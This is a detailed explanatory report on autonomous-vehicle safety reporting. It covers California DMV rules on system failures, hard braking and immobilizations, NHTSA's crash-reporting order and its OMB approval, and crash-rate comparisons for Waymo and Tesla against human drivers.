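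For test vehicles, the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines a *system failure* as a malfunction that prevents the ADS from reliably performing its part of the driving, including cases in which its performance is "degraded or inhibited". The company must report the time, coordinates and plain-language cause of each failure that led a safety driver to take over, whatever a simulation predicts would have happened without the takeover. This last condition is an improvement because it stops a company from leaving out a failure when the simulated car avoids a crash.

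*Hard braking* means that the ADS slows the vehicle by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 mph), braking harder than 5 meters per second squared (about half the force of gravity) for at least half a second. It counts only on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. The company must also state what the system identified as the reason for braking, and "no recognized object" is a permitted answer. A cluster of those answers would reveal cars that brake for nothing and risk being hit from behind.

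An *immobilization* is a stop in an active traffic lane that ends only when someone retrieves the vehicle or a human drives it. The report must state how long the vehicle was stopped, which people or systems tried to move it, and which succeeded. It must also state whether the vehicle blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks, and whether the same company had another vehicle stuck within 50 meters.

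The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* sets a shorter list of reporting requirements for robotaxi fleets in commercial service. A Level 4 robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat cannot have a reportable system failure, because a failure is counted only when a person in that seat takes over. Apart from collisions, Waymo's paid service therefore has to regularly report only its immobilizations and miles. This is still more than California's earlier disengagement rule required, since that rule did not require the service to report anything.

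Neither set of rules gives the DMV a deadline for publishing the new reports. Companies submit both full and redacted versions, and the redacted version "may be subject to disclosure" under the state's public records law. The old rule did not require publication either, but the DMV published the reports every year. It could do the same with the new reports, though companies will have some say over what the public sees.

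### The DMV's reasons, and what it gave up

The California DMV's April 2025 draft still included disengagement reports. Companies opposed them, arguing that disengagements often happen for routine reasons and are less closely tied to safety than system failures or immobilizations. The DMV accepted this argument and wrote that it no longer considered disengagements "the most meaningful metric" of safety performance.

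In explaining why it abolished disengagement reports, the California DMV mistakenly states that the former rule required companies to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. The rule's text covered only failures and cases in which safety required a takeover. Companies may have reported routine deactivations anyway, since each interpreted the rule for itself, but the DMV could have fixed that by enforcing a clearer definition, without abolishing the count.

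The DMV also dropped several reporting requirements that would have helped outsiders judge how much human support a fleet has. Its draft required companies to report the number, locations and response times of the people who retrieve stopped vehicles, but the DMV removed this after companies objected that the information changes with operational needs. It also removed a requirement to explain the causes of each hard-braking event, because collecting the explanations would take too much work. The DMV can still ask about particular incidents once it has identified them.

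When California was preparing to allow commercial driverless service in 2018, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog argued that crash and disengagement reports gave the public "a window" into the technology and should continue after deployment, according to Automotive Testing Technology International. The 2026 rules require commercial fleets to send the state their crash reports but not disengagement reports. San Francisco has complained mainly about robotaxis blocking its streets and emergency crews, a problem that immobilization reports address much more directly than disengagement reports did.

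### Ways around the new measures

Companies still have room to influence the new figures, though some are harder to manipulate than others.

System failures have the weakest definition, because the company has to decide what a malfunction is. Suppose that a test car confidently heads into a closed lane and the safety driver brakes just in time. The takeover would have counted under the old rule, because safety clearly required it. Under the new rule, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned because every component worked as designed. The DMV might disagree, since performance that bad is arguably "degraded", but it would first have to find out about the incident. Remote agents never see these confident errors, so the safety driver's takeover is especially valuable as evidence.

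The old incentive for safety drivers to wait survives too. If the driver doesn't take over, there is no system failure to report.

A company can reduce its hard braking by detecting hazards earlier, but it can also game the measure by making its cars brake more gently, which could be lethal. A car at 35 mph that brakes at 7 meters per second squared stops in about 17.5 meters, soon enough to avoid a child standing 20 meters ahead. If the company has limited braking to just under the reporting threshold of 5 meters per second squared, the car is still going about 15 mph when it reaches the child. No competent engineer would impose such a limit for every situation, but a company might be tempted to make its cars brake more gently for objects they haven't clearly identified. The speed-limit condition also excludes many city streets, where robotaxis do much of their driving.

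The immobilization measure creates a better incentive, because a company avoids a report if its car pulls out of the traffic lane before stopping, as it should. But a stop doesn't count if the car eventually drives on by itself, no matter how long that takes.

San Francisco's power cut gives a sense of how much this leaves out. Robotaxis stalled for two minutes or longer more than 1,500 times, and people had to retrieve 63 cars. If the new definition had applied that day, Waymo would have had to report at most about 63 immobilizations:

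63 ÷ 1,500 = 4%

The report would have omitted the other 96% of the stalls, including any that delayed an ambulance before the car moved off by itself.

Miles are the hardest figure to fake, since vehicles record them automatically. But the companies report only a total for each vehicle, with no breakdown by type of road. The reports on failures, immobilizations and braking include coordinates, so an analyst can see where events happened but not how many miles the fleet drove there. As in the worked example, dividing events by miles will therefore make a company that drives mostly on easy roads look better than one that doesn't.

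### Remote assistance in the new reports

Remote assistance appears in only one of the new reports. For each immobilization, a company must state whether remote assistance tried to move the vehicle. Another field lists ways the vehicle may have left the lane, including a command from a remote assistant. That option largely conflicts with the definition of an immobilization, so a company that follows the definition strictly would almost never choose it.

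The DMV will therefore learn about remote help mostly when it fails. If 10,000 cars request help in a month and remote agents get all but one moving again, the department receives a report only about the car that a crew has to retrieve. It can't tell from that report whether the fleet made 10,000 requests or ten million.

Wrong answers from agents are even less visible. Had the Austin school bus incident happened in California, Waymo would have had no collision, immobilization or hard braking to report. A police officer who saw the car pass the bus could have written a notice of noncompliance, but the notice has no field for what the agent told the car.

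The DMV could close much of this gap by requiring commercial fleets to report how many of their cars' requests for help a person answered. Fleets already report their miles each quarter, so this count would give a request rate. Publishing that rate alone would give companies a reason to make their software request help less often, much as the old reports gave safety drivers a reason to wait before taking over. Publishing it with the number of long stalls and traffic violations would be safer, because those should rise if cars stop requesting help they need.

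## Crash reports to the federal regulator

Crashes are the only events that driverless vehicle companies must regularly report to a federal agency wherever they operate in the United States. NHTSA collects the reports under its Standing General Order, first issued in June 2021. Its older reporting rules were of little use for automated vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, its justification for the order, the older reports came only every three months, covered only injuries and deaths that someone blamed on a defect, and did not show whether the vehicle had an ADS.

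### Which crashes count

The current version of NHTSA's crash reporting order is the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). Only companies that NHTSA names in the order must report crashes under it, and there were 106 of them in 2026. They include robotaxi companies, driverless truck companies and equipment makers. Most large carmakers are also named, because the order covers Level 2 driver assistance as well.

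A listed company must report a crash within five calendar days if its ADS was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended, and if at least one of these things happened:

- someone died
- someone went to a hospital for treatment
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other "vulnerable road user"
- an air bag opened
- a tow truck took a vehicle away

The same list applies to Level 2 systems, except for tow-aways. It doesn't matter who was at fault or which vehicle the injured person was in. If a driver runs a red light, hits a Waymo and goes to the hospital, Waymo has to report the crash. The automated vehicle doesn't have to touch anything. If a robotaxi brakes for no reason and two cars behind it collide, opening an air bag in either car, the robotaxi's operator must report the crash.

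A company must report a less serious ADS crash by the 15th of the following month if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, it must report the crash only if its vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or object. For example, Waymo would have to report a crash in which its car scrapes a post, but not one in which another driver hits its car at a red light and causes $600 in damage.

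The deadlines run from when the company has "notice" of the crash. Notice can come from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if the company has not verified the information. If the company later learns something materially new about a crash it had to report within five days, such as a more serious injury, it must file an update by the 15th of the next month. But NHTSA does not require the company to look for new facts.

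A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day. For one report that is 30 days late, the most it could pay is:

30 × $27,874 = $836,220

The maximum penalty for a related series of violations is about $139 million. One late report would cost Tesla or Waymo very little, but repeated late reports could be expensive.

### The 30-second rule

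Without a time window, a company could avoid a report whenever its software disengaged just before an impact. NHTSA says the 30-second window allows for the time a handover takes and for confusion about who is driving. The order also counts a system as engaged if someone tried and failed to switch it on during that window.

The rule fits remote driving less well because it depends on when the ADS was last engaged, so it can miss a crash that a remote driver causes. At Tesla's 10 mph limit for remote driving, a car covers 440 feet in 30 seconds. If a remote driver switched off the ADS, drove for 31 seconds and hit a pedestrian, the order would apparently not require a report. This may never have happened, and Tesla marked its system as engaged in all five of its known remote-driving crashes.

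### What changed between 2021 and 2025

NHTSA served the first version of the order on 108 companies, according to *NHTSA amends standing general order on automated vehicle crash reporting* (2021), on the legal blog Inside Global Tech. It has amended the order three times since. Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023) explains that the second amendment relaxed the deadline for crashes that were reportable only because an air bag deployed or a vehicle was towed away. The third amendment made much larger changes.

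| Version | Took effect | Main requirements or changes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | June 2021 | Serious crashes within one day, with an update on the tenth day; all other ADS crashes monthly |
| First amendment | August 2021 | Companies file through an online portal; no change of substance |
| Second amendment | May 2023 | One report within five days if the only trigger is an air bag or a tow-away |
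| Third amendment | June 2025 | Five days for all serious crashes; a damage threshold for minor ones; fewer updates and no duplicate reports |

NHTSA says it dropped the one-day deadline because companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays to meet it, while the agency often didn't follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted NHTSA directly after a particularly serious crash. The agency estimates that the order now takes companies 19,208 hours of work a year, down from 31,319.

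Some of the other changes reduced the information that companies must report. Under NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), a company had to report every ADS crash, however slight. It had to report within a day if a cyclist or pedestrian was involved in almost any way, even if they weren't hit. For example, if a robotaxi swerved around a cyclist and damaged a parked car in 2024, the company had to tell NHTSA within a day. Now the company would include that crash in a monthly report, and would never have to update that report unless the crash turned out to meet one of the five-day conditions.

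The damage threshold mostly removes cases in which another vehicle hit a stationary robotaxi. NHTSA says that such minor crashes seldom gave it anything to act on. That is probably true of any single crash, but a hundred of them could show that a fleet often stops where other drivers don't expect it to. Nobody has to report these crashes now if the damage from each costs less than $1,000 to repair.

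Before 2025, a company with nothing to report had to say so every month. This was tedious, but it meant that a company that failed to report a crash would have made a false statement. Now, a company that files nothing may have had no crashes or may have failed to report them. Earlier versions of the reporting order also required the carmaker, the software developer and the operator to each report the same crash. NHTSA found that the duplicates caused confusion, and it now requires a second report only when another company has materially different information.

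### Whether the order lapsed in 2026

The order lasts until April 2028, because its third amendment runs for three years from April 24, 2025. The law firm Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* gives an expiry date of April 2026, but that is when the 2023 version would have ended.

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, NHTSA also needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to collect the reports. On June 30, 2021, a day after NHTSA asked, OMB approved the order for six months (NHTSA, 2021). The most recent known approval, on March 6, 2023, was for three years.

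That approval very probably lapsed in the spring of 2026. On March 4, NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) announced that the agency would ask OMB to extend a "currently approved" collection. A second notice on May 26, NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), instead requests the "reinstatement of a previously approved" collection, a term agencies use when an approval has expired. NHTSA also changed "existing approval" to "previous approval" in a sentence about receiving reports. Its supporting statement uses both "extension" and "reinstatement", but the dates also suggest a lapse. The Act requires a 60-day comment period before an agency sends its request to OMB, and NHTSA started that period two days before the third anniversary of the approval, too late to renew on time.

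A lapse matters because, according to the May notice, nobody has to respond to a federal collection of information that lacks a valid OMB number. If NHTSA tried to fine a company for missing a deadline during the lapse, the company would have a strong defense. The agency could still demand the same facts from a company under investigation.

In practice, the reports continued. Tesla had filed four more about its robotaxis by July, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*. It is unclear whether OMB has since restored its approval. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which it would not have to reissue every few years but which would still require OMB's approval.

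### The arguments over renewal

NHTSA received 14 comments on its March notice, four of them from the same person. Most supported a three-year renewal. The agency rejected every change proposed in the comments.

The nonprofit Consumer Reports (2026) supported renewal but objected to the rule on notice. A carmaker that collects data from its vehicles can choose not to collect the data that would reveal a crash, and then it has nothing to report. Ford, for example, collected data to evaluate its BlueCruise driver assistance but did not design the program to transmit crash data. It learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and of another in Philadelphia a month later from NTSB investigators. Consumer Reports wants companies that can detect crashes to be required to do so.

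NHTSA replied that its definition already covers notice from any source. That doesn't address the complaint, which is about companies that avoid receiving notice at all. The problem is much smaller for robotaxis. Their operators own or manage the fleets, track the cars constantly and have to fetch any that break down, so they would almost certainly notice a serious crash.

The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), opposed renewing the order in its current form. It argued that NHTSA underestimates the work, because a carmaker has to check every crash it hears about to find the few that it must report. From 2018 to 2022, the industry sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 claims and notices a year under the older rules. Level 2 systems were available in roughly half of new vehicles by the 2025 model year, so the share that needs checking keeps growing. The group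 asked NHTSA to:

- stop collecting reports on Level 2 systems
- drop reports of ADS crashes with less than $1,000 of damage
- shorten the window from 30 seconds to five
- count business days instead of calendar days

It also wanted a single national database that would prevent states from requiring their own reports.

The objection about workload is somewhat persuasive for Level 2 cars, which millions of people own privately, but much less so for robotaxis. NHTSA expects about 5,425 reportable ADS crashes a year and two hours of work on each report, so reporting takes little work for the companies whose vehicles most need scrutiny.

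The five-second window is a bad idea for driverless vehicles. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation takes it from a European regulation on driver assistance, where a driver should always be watching the road. If an ADS hands a difficult situation to a person who needs six seconds to understand it, and the vehicle then crashes, the handover may well be the cause, but the crash would fall outside the window. NHTSA kept 30 seconds and said it would reconsider the question when it writes the permanent regulation.

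### One crash in four documents

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica. The case is an example of what the federal crash reporting system produces when it works.

| Date | Document | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| January 23 | Waymo's first message to NHTSA | A Waymo had struck a child near an elementary school that day |
| January 28 | Waymo's required report | The standard form, with fields for the vehicle, road, crash and injuries, and a narrative |
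| January 28 | NHTSA's opening summary | The setting, the girl's minor injuries, and the questions for investigators |
| March 3 | NTSB's preliminary report | Speeds, distances, the sequence of events on video, and what the remote agent did |

The girl did not need an ambulance, but the crash still qualified for a five-day report because a vehicle had hit a pedestrian. Waymo filed on the last permitted day. Under the 2023 version of the order, its report would have been due on January 24. The longer deadline did no harm here, since NHTSA already knew about the crash from Waymo's message. But the order did not require that message, and a company with more to hide could have waited until the fifth day to notify the agency.

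NHTSA opened the investigation with a two-page summary, *ODI Resume* (2026), which lists the required report as the prompt. The summary notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. It says investigators will examine whether the car showed enough caution near a school at drop-off time, as well as speed limits and Waymo's response after the impact.

Five weeks later, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) corrected part of NHTSA's account. NHTSA had written that the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. Video from the car and from a school camera showed that the SUV was waiting in a line of five vehicles at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last vehicle and ran between it and the SUV. This may strengthen the case that the Waymo should have gone more slowly, because children get out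 of cars lined up outside a school at 8:30 in the morning.

The NTSB also found that the Waymo had been traveling at 17 mph in a 25-mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph zone. It is unclear from the preliminary report whether the car had exceeded 15 mph in the slower zone. At a steady 17 mph, it would have left that zone only 1.6 seconds earlier, but it had just turned left after stopping at the school, so it was probably still speeding up and may have stayed within the limit.

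It does describe what the remote agent did after the crash. None of the order's three requests for reports mentions remote assistance, so a company can choose whether to describe such help in the narrative.

### What companies may withhold

NHTSA publishes the reports each month as a data file. It removes personal details, including the last six digits of the vehicle's identification number, and gives the month of the crash but not the day. Companies can also claim that three fields contain confidential business information:

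1. the name of the software version
2. whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, the places and conditions it was designed for
3. the narrative

To withhold part of a narrative, a company puts brackets around the text and sends NHTSA a separate request with reasons. NHTSA instructs companies to keep these requests narrow. But it keeps the text secret until its chief counsel has decided, so a company that brackets the whole narrative keeps all of it from the public in the meantime. Text may therefore be blacked out in the public file only because a company asked for secrecy.

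The narrative is the most useful field in a crash report because it explains how the facts in the other fields fit together. Tesla withheld every robotaxi narrative until May 2026, which kept its remote-driving crashes hidden.

Tesla's newer robotaxi reports are readable. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* includes one from September 2026, which describes a car in Dallas that drove over a pothole at about 29 mph with two riders on board. One rider later claimed to have sought medical care. The report shows how broadly the order applies, since few people would call driving over a pothole a crash.

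The change does not extend to Tesla's driver assistance. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that two fatal crashes came to light in September in which Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with the system engaged, and that Tesla had redacted the reasons. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, reports that a month later Tesla confirmed its system was engaged when a car crossed a median in New Jersey and killed a man, but redacted that report too. Tesla has been just as secretive outside the order. When NHTSA asked it 21 questions about how the Cybercab meets federal safety standards, its public reply contained no information, according to Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*.

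Companies can reasonably keep some details secret, such as how a particular sensor failed, because a competitor might learn from them. But a company can withhold a sentence about a sensor and still say that its car turned left into a fence. Waymo and Zoox publish enough of their narratives for outsiders to search them for cases of remote driving, with no sign of harm to either business. Consumer Reports argues that the details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever" be confidential. NHTSA answered that federal law binds it, but that it would keep reviewing whether it can release more.

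### Late reports

In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's compliance with the order. The agency had found numerous reports that Tesla filed several months or more after the crashes, although most were due within one or five days. Tesla sent many of them in a single batch. It told the agency that a data collection problem had caused the delay and that it had fixed the problem. NHTSA said it would investigate the cause and check whether any crashes were still unreported and whether the filed reports were complete.

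Tesla's robotaxi service was only two months old at the time, so most of these crashes must have involved ordinary Teslas with driver assistance. The delay still matters for robotaxis because the same company runs both reporting systems. A faulty data system is a plausible excuse, and a late report does not prove that anyone meant to hide a crash. But whatever the cause, camera footage, road markings and witnesses' memories may all be gone by the time NHTSA hears of a crash, which is why the order requires reports so soon.

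NHTSA relies mainly on the companies to report their own crashes. It compares the reports with police records, news stories and complaints, but it rejected suggestions to require independent verification, partly because this would delay the reports. These checks work best for conspicuous crashes and are weaker when a company reports a crash but leaves something out, as Cruise did in October 2023.

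### California's collision report

California has also collected crash reports, and for years it required more than the federal regulator in some respects. A company testing automated vehicles had to tell the DMV within ten days about any collision that caused injury, death or any amount of damage. It had to report even if its safety driver had been in control, and to state which mode the car was in. The DMV put the completed forms on its website, with the date, place and a description of what happened.

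That made the state's reports easier for an ordinary reader to use, since anyone could look up a crash on a particular street and read the company's account of it. But the reports contained little information about commercial service, because the duty to report applied to testing.

The April 2026 rules close that gap by requiring companies in commercial service to send the DMV the federal report too. The state requirement also covers any permit holder that NHTSA has not named. A lapse in OMB's approval would not affect it, because the Paperwork Reduction Act limits federal agencies, not states. However, a state that relies on the federal report also misses what that report leaves out, such as a crash that causes only a $600 dent.

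NHTSA wants fewer separate state rules and called them an "onerous patchwork" in its May notice. A company that runs the same software in ten states would clearly be better off filing one form than ten. But California's reporting requirement is a useful safeguard as long as the federal one depends on an order that NHTSA has to renew and an approval it has already let expire.

### Events without a crash

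If a vehicle hits nothing, the order requires no report, even if the vehicle broke the law, blocked an ambulance or nearly killed someone. Waymo told NHTSA that the school bus violations behind its December 2025 recall involved no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The agency therefore had to learn of the violations in other ways.

In September 2026, someone petitioned NHTSA to investigate claims that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, and supplied links to three videos. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) on the petition lists no crashes or injuries. Tesla's cars record their own speed and location, so the company could probably check the claim across its whole fleet in an afternoon, while NHTSA had to start with the videos.

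NHTSA learns of stoppages mainly through complaints from cities and emergency services. In July 2026, its head said there was a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). NHTSA gave companies until the end of the month to present solutions (Popa, *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, 2026). It could see the pattern without a reporting rule, but it had no count of incidents to help it judge whether the companies' solutions work.

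Later that month, the government said it was working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Meanwhile, NHTSA has withdrawn its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary safety and transparency program for companies that make or run automated vehicles, according to the law firm Crowell's *NHTSA proposes updates to federal brake standards for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The program could have been a source of data.

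Some commenters asked NHTSA to collect near misses as well. It refused because this would increase the burden on companies and because it wants the order to focus on the kinds of incident that have most often helped its investigations. It also declined to ask for the miles each fleet drives, which anyone would need to calculate a crash rate.

The refusal to require reports of near misses is the harder one to defend. Near misses are far more common than serious crashes, so reports of them could reveal a fault before it hurts anyone. They are difficult to define, but California's rule on hard braking shows that a regulator can at least choose a measurable event that often accompanies one. If the Waymo in Santa Monica had stopped a foot short of the girl, the order would not have required a report, although there would still have been the same question about whether it was driving too fast past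 a line of cars outside a school.

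## What crash-rate studies can and cannot show

Crash reports alone can't show whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers, because a fleet that drives more will also crash more. Researchers therefore divide crashes by distance:

crash rate = crashes ÷ miles driven

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or about 182 in all. It estimates that human drivers would have had 3.77 per million over the same distance, or about 1,023, which makes Waymo's rate 82% lower. Calculating Waymo's rate requires little more than counting crashes and miles, but the human rate depends on several adjustments.

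### Matching the human drivers

The benchmark has to count the same thing as the robotaxi figure. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so 3.3 is the right comparison. Using 1.9 would make the robotaxis' crash rate look about 1.8 times as high, relative to the benchmark, as it is.

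Crash rates for driverless cars should be compared with those of people driving in similar places. For its human benchmark, Waymo uses police crash records and traffic estimates from the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crowded districts have more crashes per mile. It can't adjust for the time of day, because the traffic estimates are annual averages.

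Severity is the hardest to match. A robotaxi company must report many small bumps that a human driver would never mention to the police. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of human injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate to allow for them:

2.56 ÷ (1 − 0.32) = 3.77

The result depends on this correction, but not very heavily:

| Human injury crashes that go unreported | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
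|---|---|---|
| None | 2.56 | 74% |
| 32% | 3.77 | 82% |
| 50% | 5.13 | 87% |

Correcting for unreported crashes matters much more for crashes that damage only property. Waymo gives two figures for the share of these that go unreported, 60% and 69.7%. Adjusting for the first multiplies the human crash rate by 2.5, and adjusting for the second multiplies it by 3.3, so comparisons of minor crashes are much less reliable.

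### Waymo's results

Waymo makes no correction for unreported crashes in its other main categories, which probably understates its advantage there. The intervals below come from a standard Poisson calculation that treats the human rate as exact:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
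| Air bag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals account only for chance, so an error in the benchmark could move a result outside them. The last row is based on only three Waymo crashes, against about 58 expected. Waymo confirms these cases from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Two more confirmed cases would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

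The reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. In absolute numbers, the biggest drop is at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles instead of an expected 404. They had seven injury crashes with pedestrians instead of an expected 93. Rear-end crashes fell by only about half and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

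Waymo calculates its crash rates using the same methods as its peer-reviewed papers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), the latest of these, covers 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. In an earlier paper, the same group found an 80% reduction in injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. The advantage has lasted while the total distance grew about eightfold.

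### Checks from outside the company

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the federal crash narratives from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. Over about 50 million driverless miles, they judged that 64 Waymo crashes met this test, 39 of them only as a "maybe". Waymo's resulting crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers', with an interval of 60% to 75%.

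Their judgment about which crashes to count has an enormous effect:

| Waymo crashes counted | Crashes | Per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 4.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| Definitely or maybe reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| All on public roads | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |

The last row is an unfair comparison because it compares every crash Waymo reported, however minor, with only the human crashes that were reported to police. But it shows how someone could use accurate data to argue that Waymo is much worse than human drivers. The two rates would be equal if about 203 of the 372 crashes were reportable. For that to be true, Teoh and colleagues must have misjudged well over a hundred crashes, which is very unlikely.

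Teoh and colleagues found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure. But the two analyses used very different human benchmarks for San Francisco, 1.27 injury crashes per million miles for Teoh and colleagues and 6.71 for Waymo. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the gap. Most of the rest is probably due to geography, because the IIHS benchmark includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo's gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive. The IIHS benchmark is probably too low for those districts, but even against it, Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco.

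The IIHS study isn't fully independent. It uses Waymo's own mileage figures, and Teoh and Kidd had earlier written a checklist for such studies with Waymo staff.

Insurance claims data don't depend on what people tell the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared other people's claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims and no bodily injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports later results over 25.3 million miles, with property claims 88% lower and injury claims 92% lower. Against drivers of recent car models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so having newer cars explains little of Waymo's advantage. Claims also reflect blame better than crash counts do. However, people may hesitate to make a weak claim against a car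 that filmed the crash.

The same general method can also show a driverless fleet crashing more often than human drivers. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Chen and Shladover compared crashes per million miles in San Francisco. Waymo's rate was lower than that of human Uber drivers, and Cruise's was significantly higher. The data covered only about one million driverless miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise.

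### Comparing crashes without mileage

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the kinds of crash that driverless cars and human drivers have, which doesn't require mileage data. This method can cover every company that reports crashes, but it can't show who crashes more often. In rear-end crashes above a set severity, driverless cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times they were hit, while human drivers do each equally often.

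Jang also measured the effect of empty cars. A car with nobody inside has nobody in it to hurt, and about half of the driverless cars in these crashes were empty. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless cars' crashes and 66% of the human ones. When Jang counted only occupied driverless cars, the 28% rose to 44%:

(66 − 44) ÷ (66 − 28) = 58%

Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap in severity. Waymo replies that its air bags open whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes that set off an air bag have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer to the suspicion that empty cars explain most of its result.

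Jang had a language model classify the crashes from the companies' narratives. In 26 cases, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Jang attributes this to how the companies framed the events. Human readers may be less affected by the framing than the model was, but they depend on the same narratives.

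### Mileage and Tesla's crash rate

No federal rule requires companies to report their mileage. Waymo's cars would match the human injury rate only if they had driven less than a fifth of the distance it reported, so an error in its mileage is unlikely to reverse its result. But outsiders can't divide the total into miles with and without passengers, so they can't calculate a separate crash rate for cars carrying passengers.

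Researchers have to estimate how many miles the industry as a whole has driven. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) starts from about 170 million Waymo miles by the end of 2025 and scales them up by Waymo's estimated share of the industry, which gives 250 million miles if that share is 68% and about 347 million if it is 49%. The paper estimates that incidents with injury or property damage fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. Some of that fall probably came from a change to NHTSA's order that took effect in June 2025 and meant companies no longer had to report many minor crashes.

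Tesla's crash rate is even less certain. Dividing the 43 robotaxi crashes that Motorhead counted by the 10 million autonomous miles that Tesla has announced gives:

43 ÷ 10 = 4.3 crashes per million miles

Chance alone would give an interval of about 3.1 to 5.8 crashes per million miles, but two other problems are worse. The crash and mileage totals may not cover the same period, and the 10 million miles may exclude miles driven with a human supervisor. If those miles are excluded, the rate is too high, because some of the 43 crashes happened with a safety monitor on board.

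Tesla's 4.3 is close to the IIHS figure of 4.06 for human drivers, but the similarity doesn't show that its robotaxis are about as safe as people, because Tesla's count includes minor crashes, such as the tree stump crash in Houston, that most drivers would never report to the police. A fair comparison would sort the crashes by severity, as Teoh and colleagues did for Waymo, but until May 2026 Tesla withheld the narratives needed to do that.

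*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) gives about 1.5 million miles per minor collision for Tesla's supervised driver assistance, compared with 0.23 million for average human driving. These figures don't show how safe the system would be without supervision, because a person supervises every mile. The paper also notes that such disclosures generally don't compare similar cars or drivers.

### Why deaths remain uncertain

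Fatal crashes are so rare that even 271 million miles may not be enough to compare a driverless fleet's fatal crash rate with that of human drivers. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 0.022 per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have only 1.1 fatal crashes on average over 50 million miles. Waymo had none over its first 50 million, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result.

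At the same human rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about six:

271.3 × 0.022 = 6.0

Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes. Its three crashes with serious injury or death include any fatal ones, so the number should be between zero and three, unless a case still lacks a police report. Each possibility supports a different conclusion:

| Fatal Waymo crashes | Rate as a share of the human rate, 95% interval |
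|---|---|
| 0 | 0–62% |
| 1 | 0.4–93% |
| 2 | 4–121% |
| 3 | 10–147% |

With two or three fatal crashes, the data couldn't rule out that Waymo's cars are as deadly as human drivers. For injury crashes, the same calculation gives an interval of 15% to 21%, so Waymo's advantage is beyond reasonable doubt if the benchmark is roughly right.

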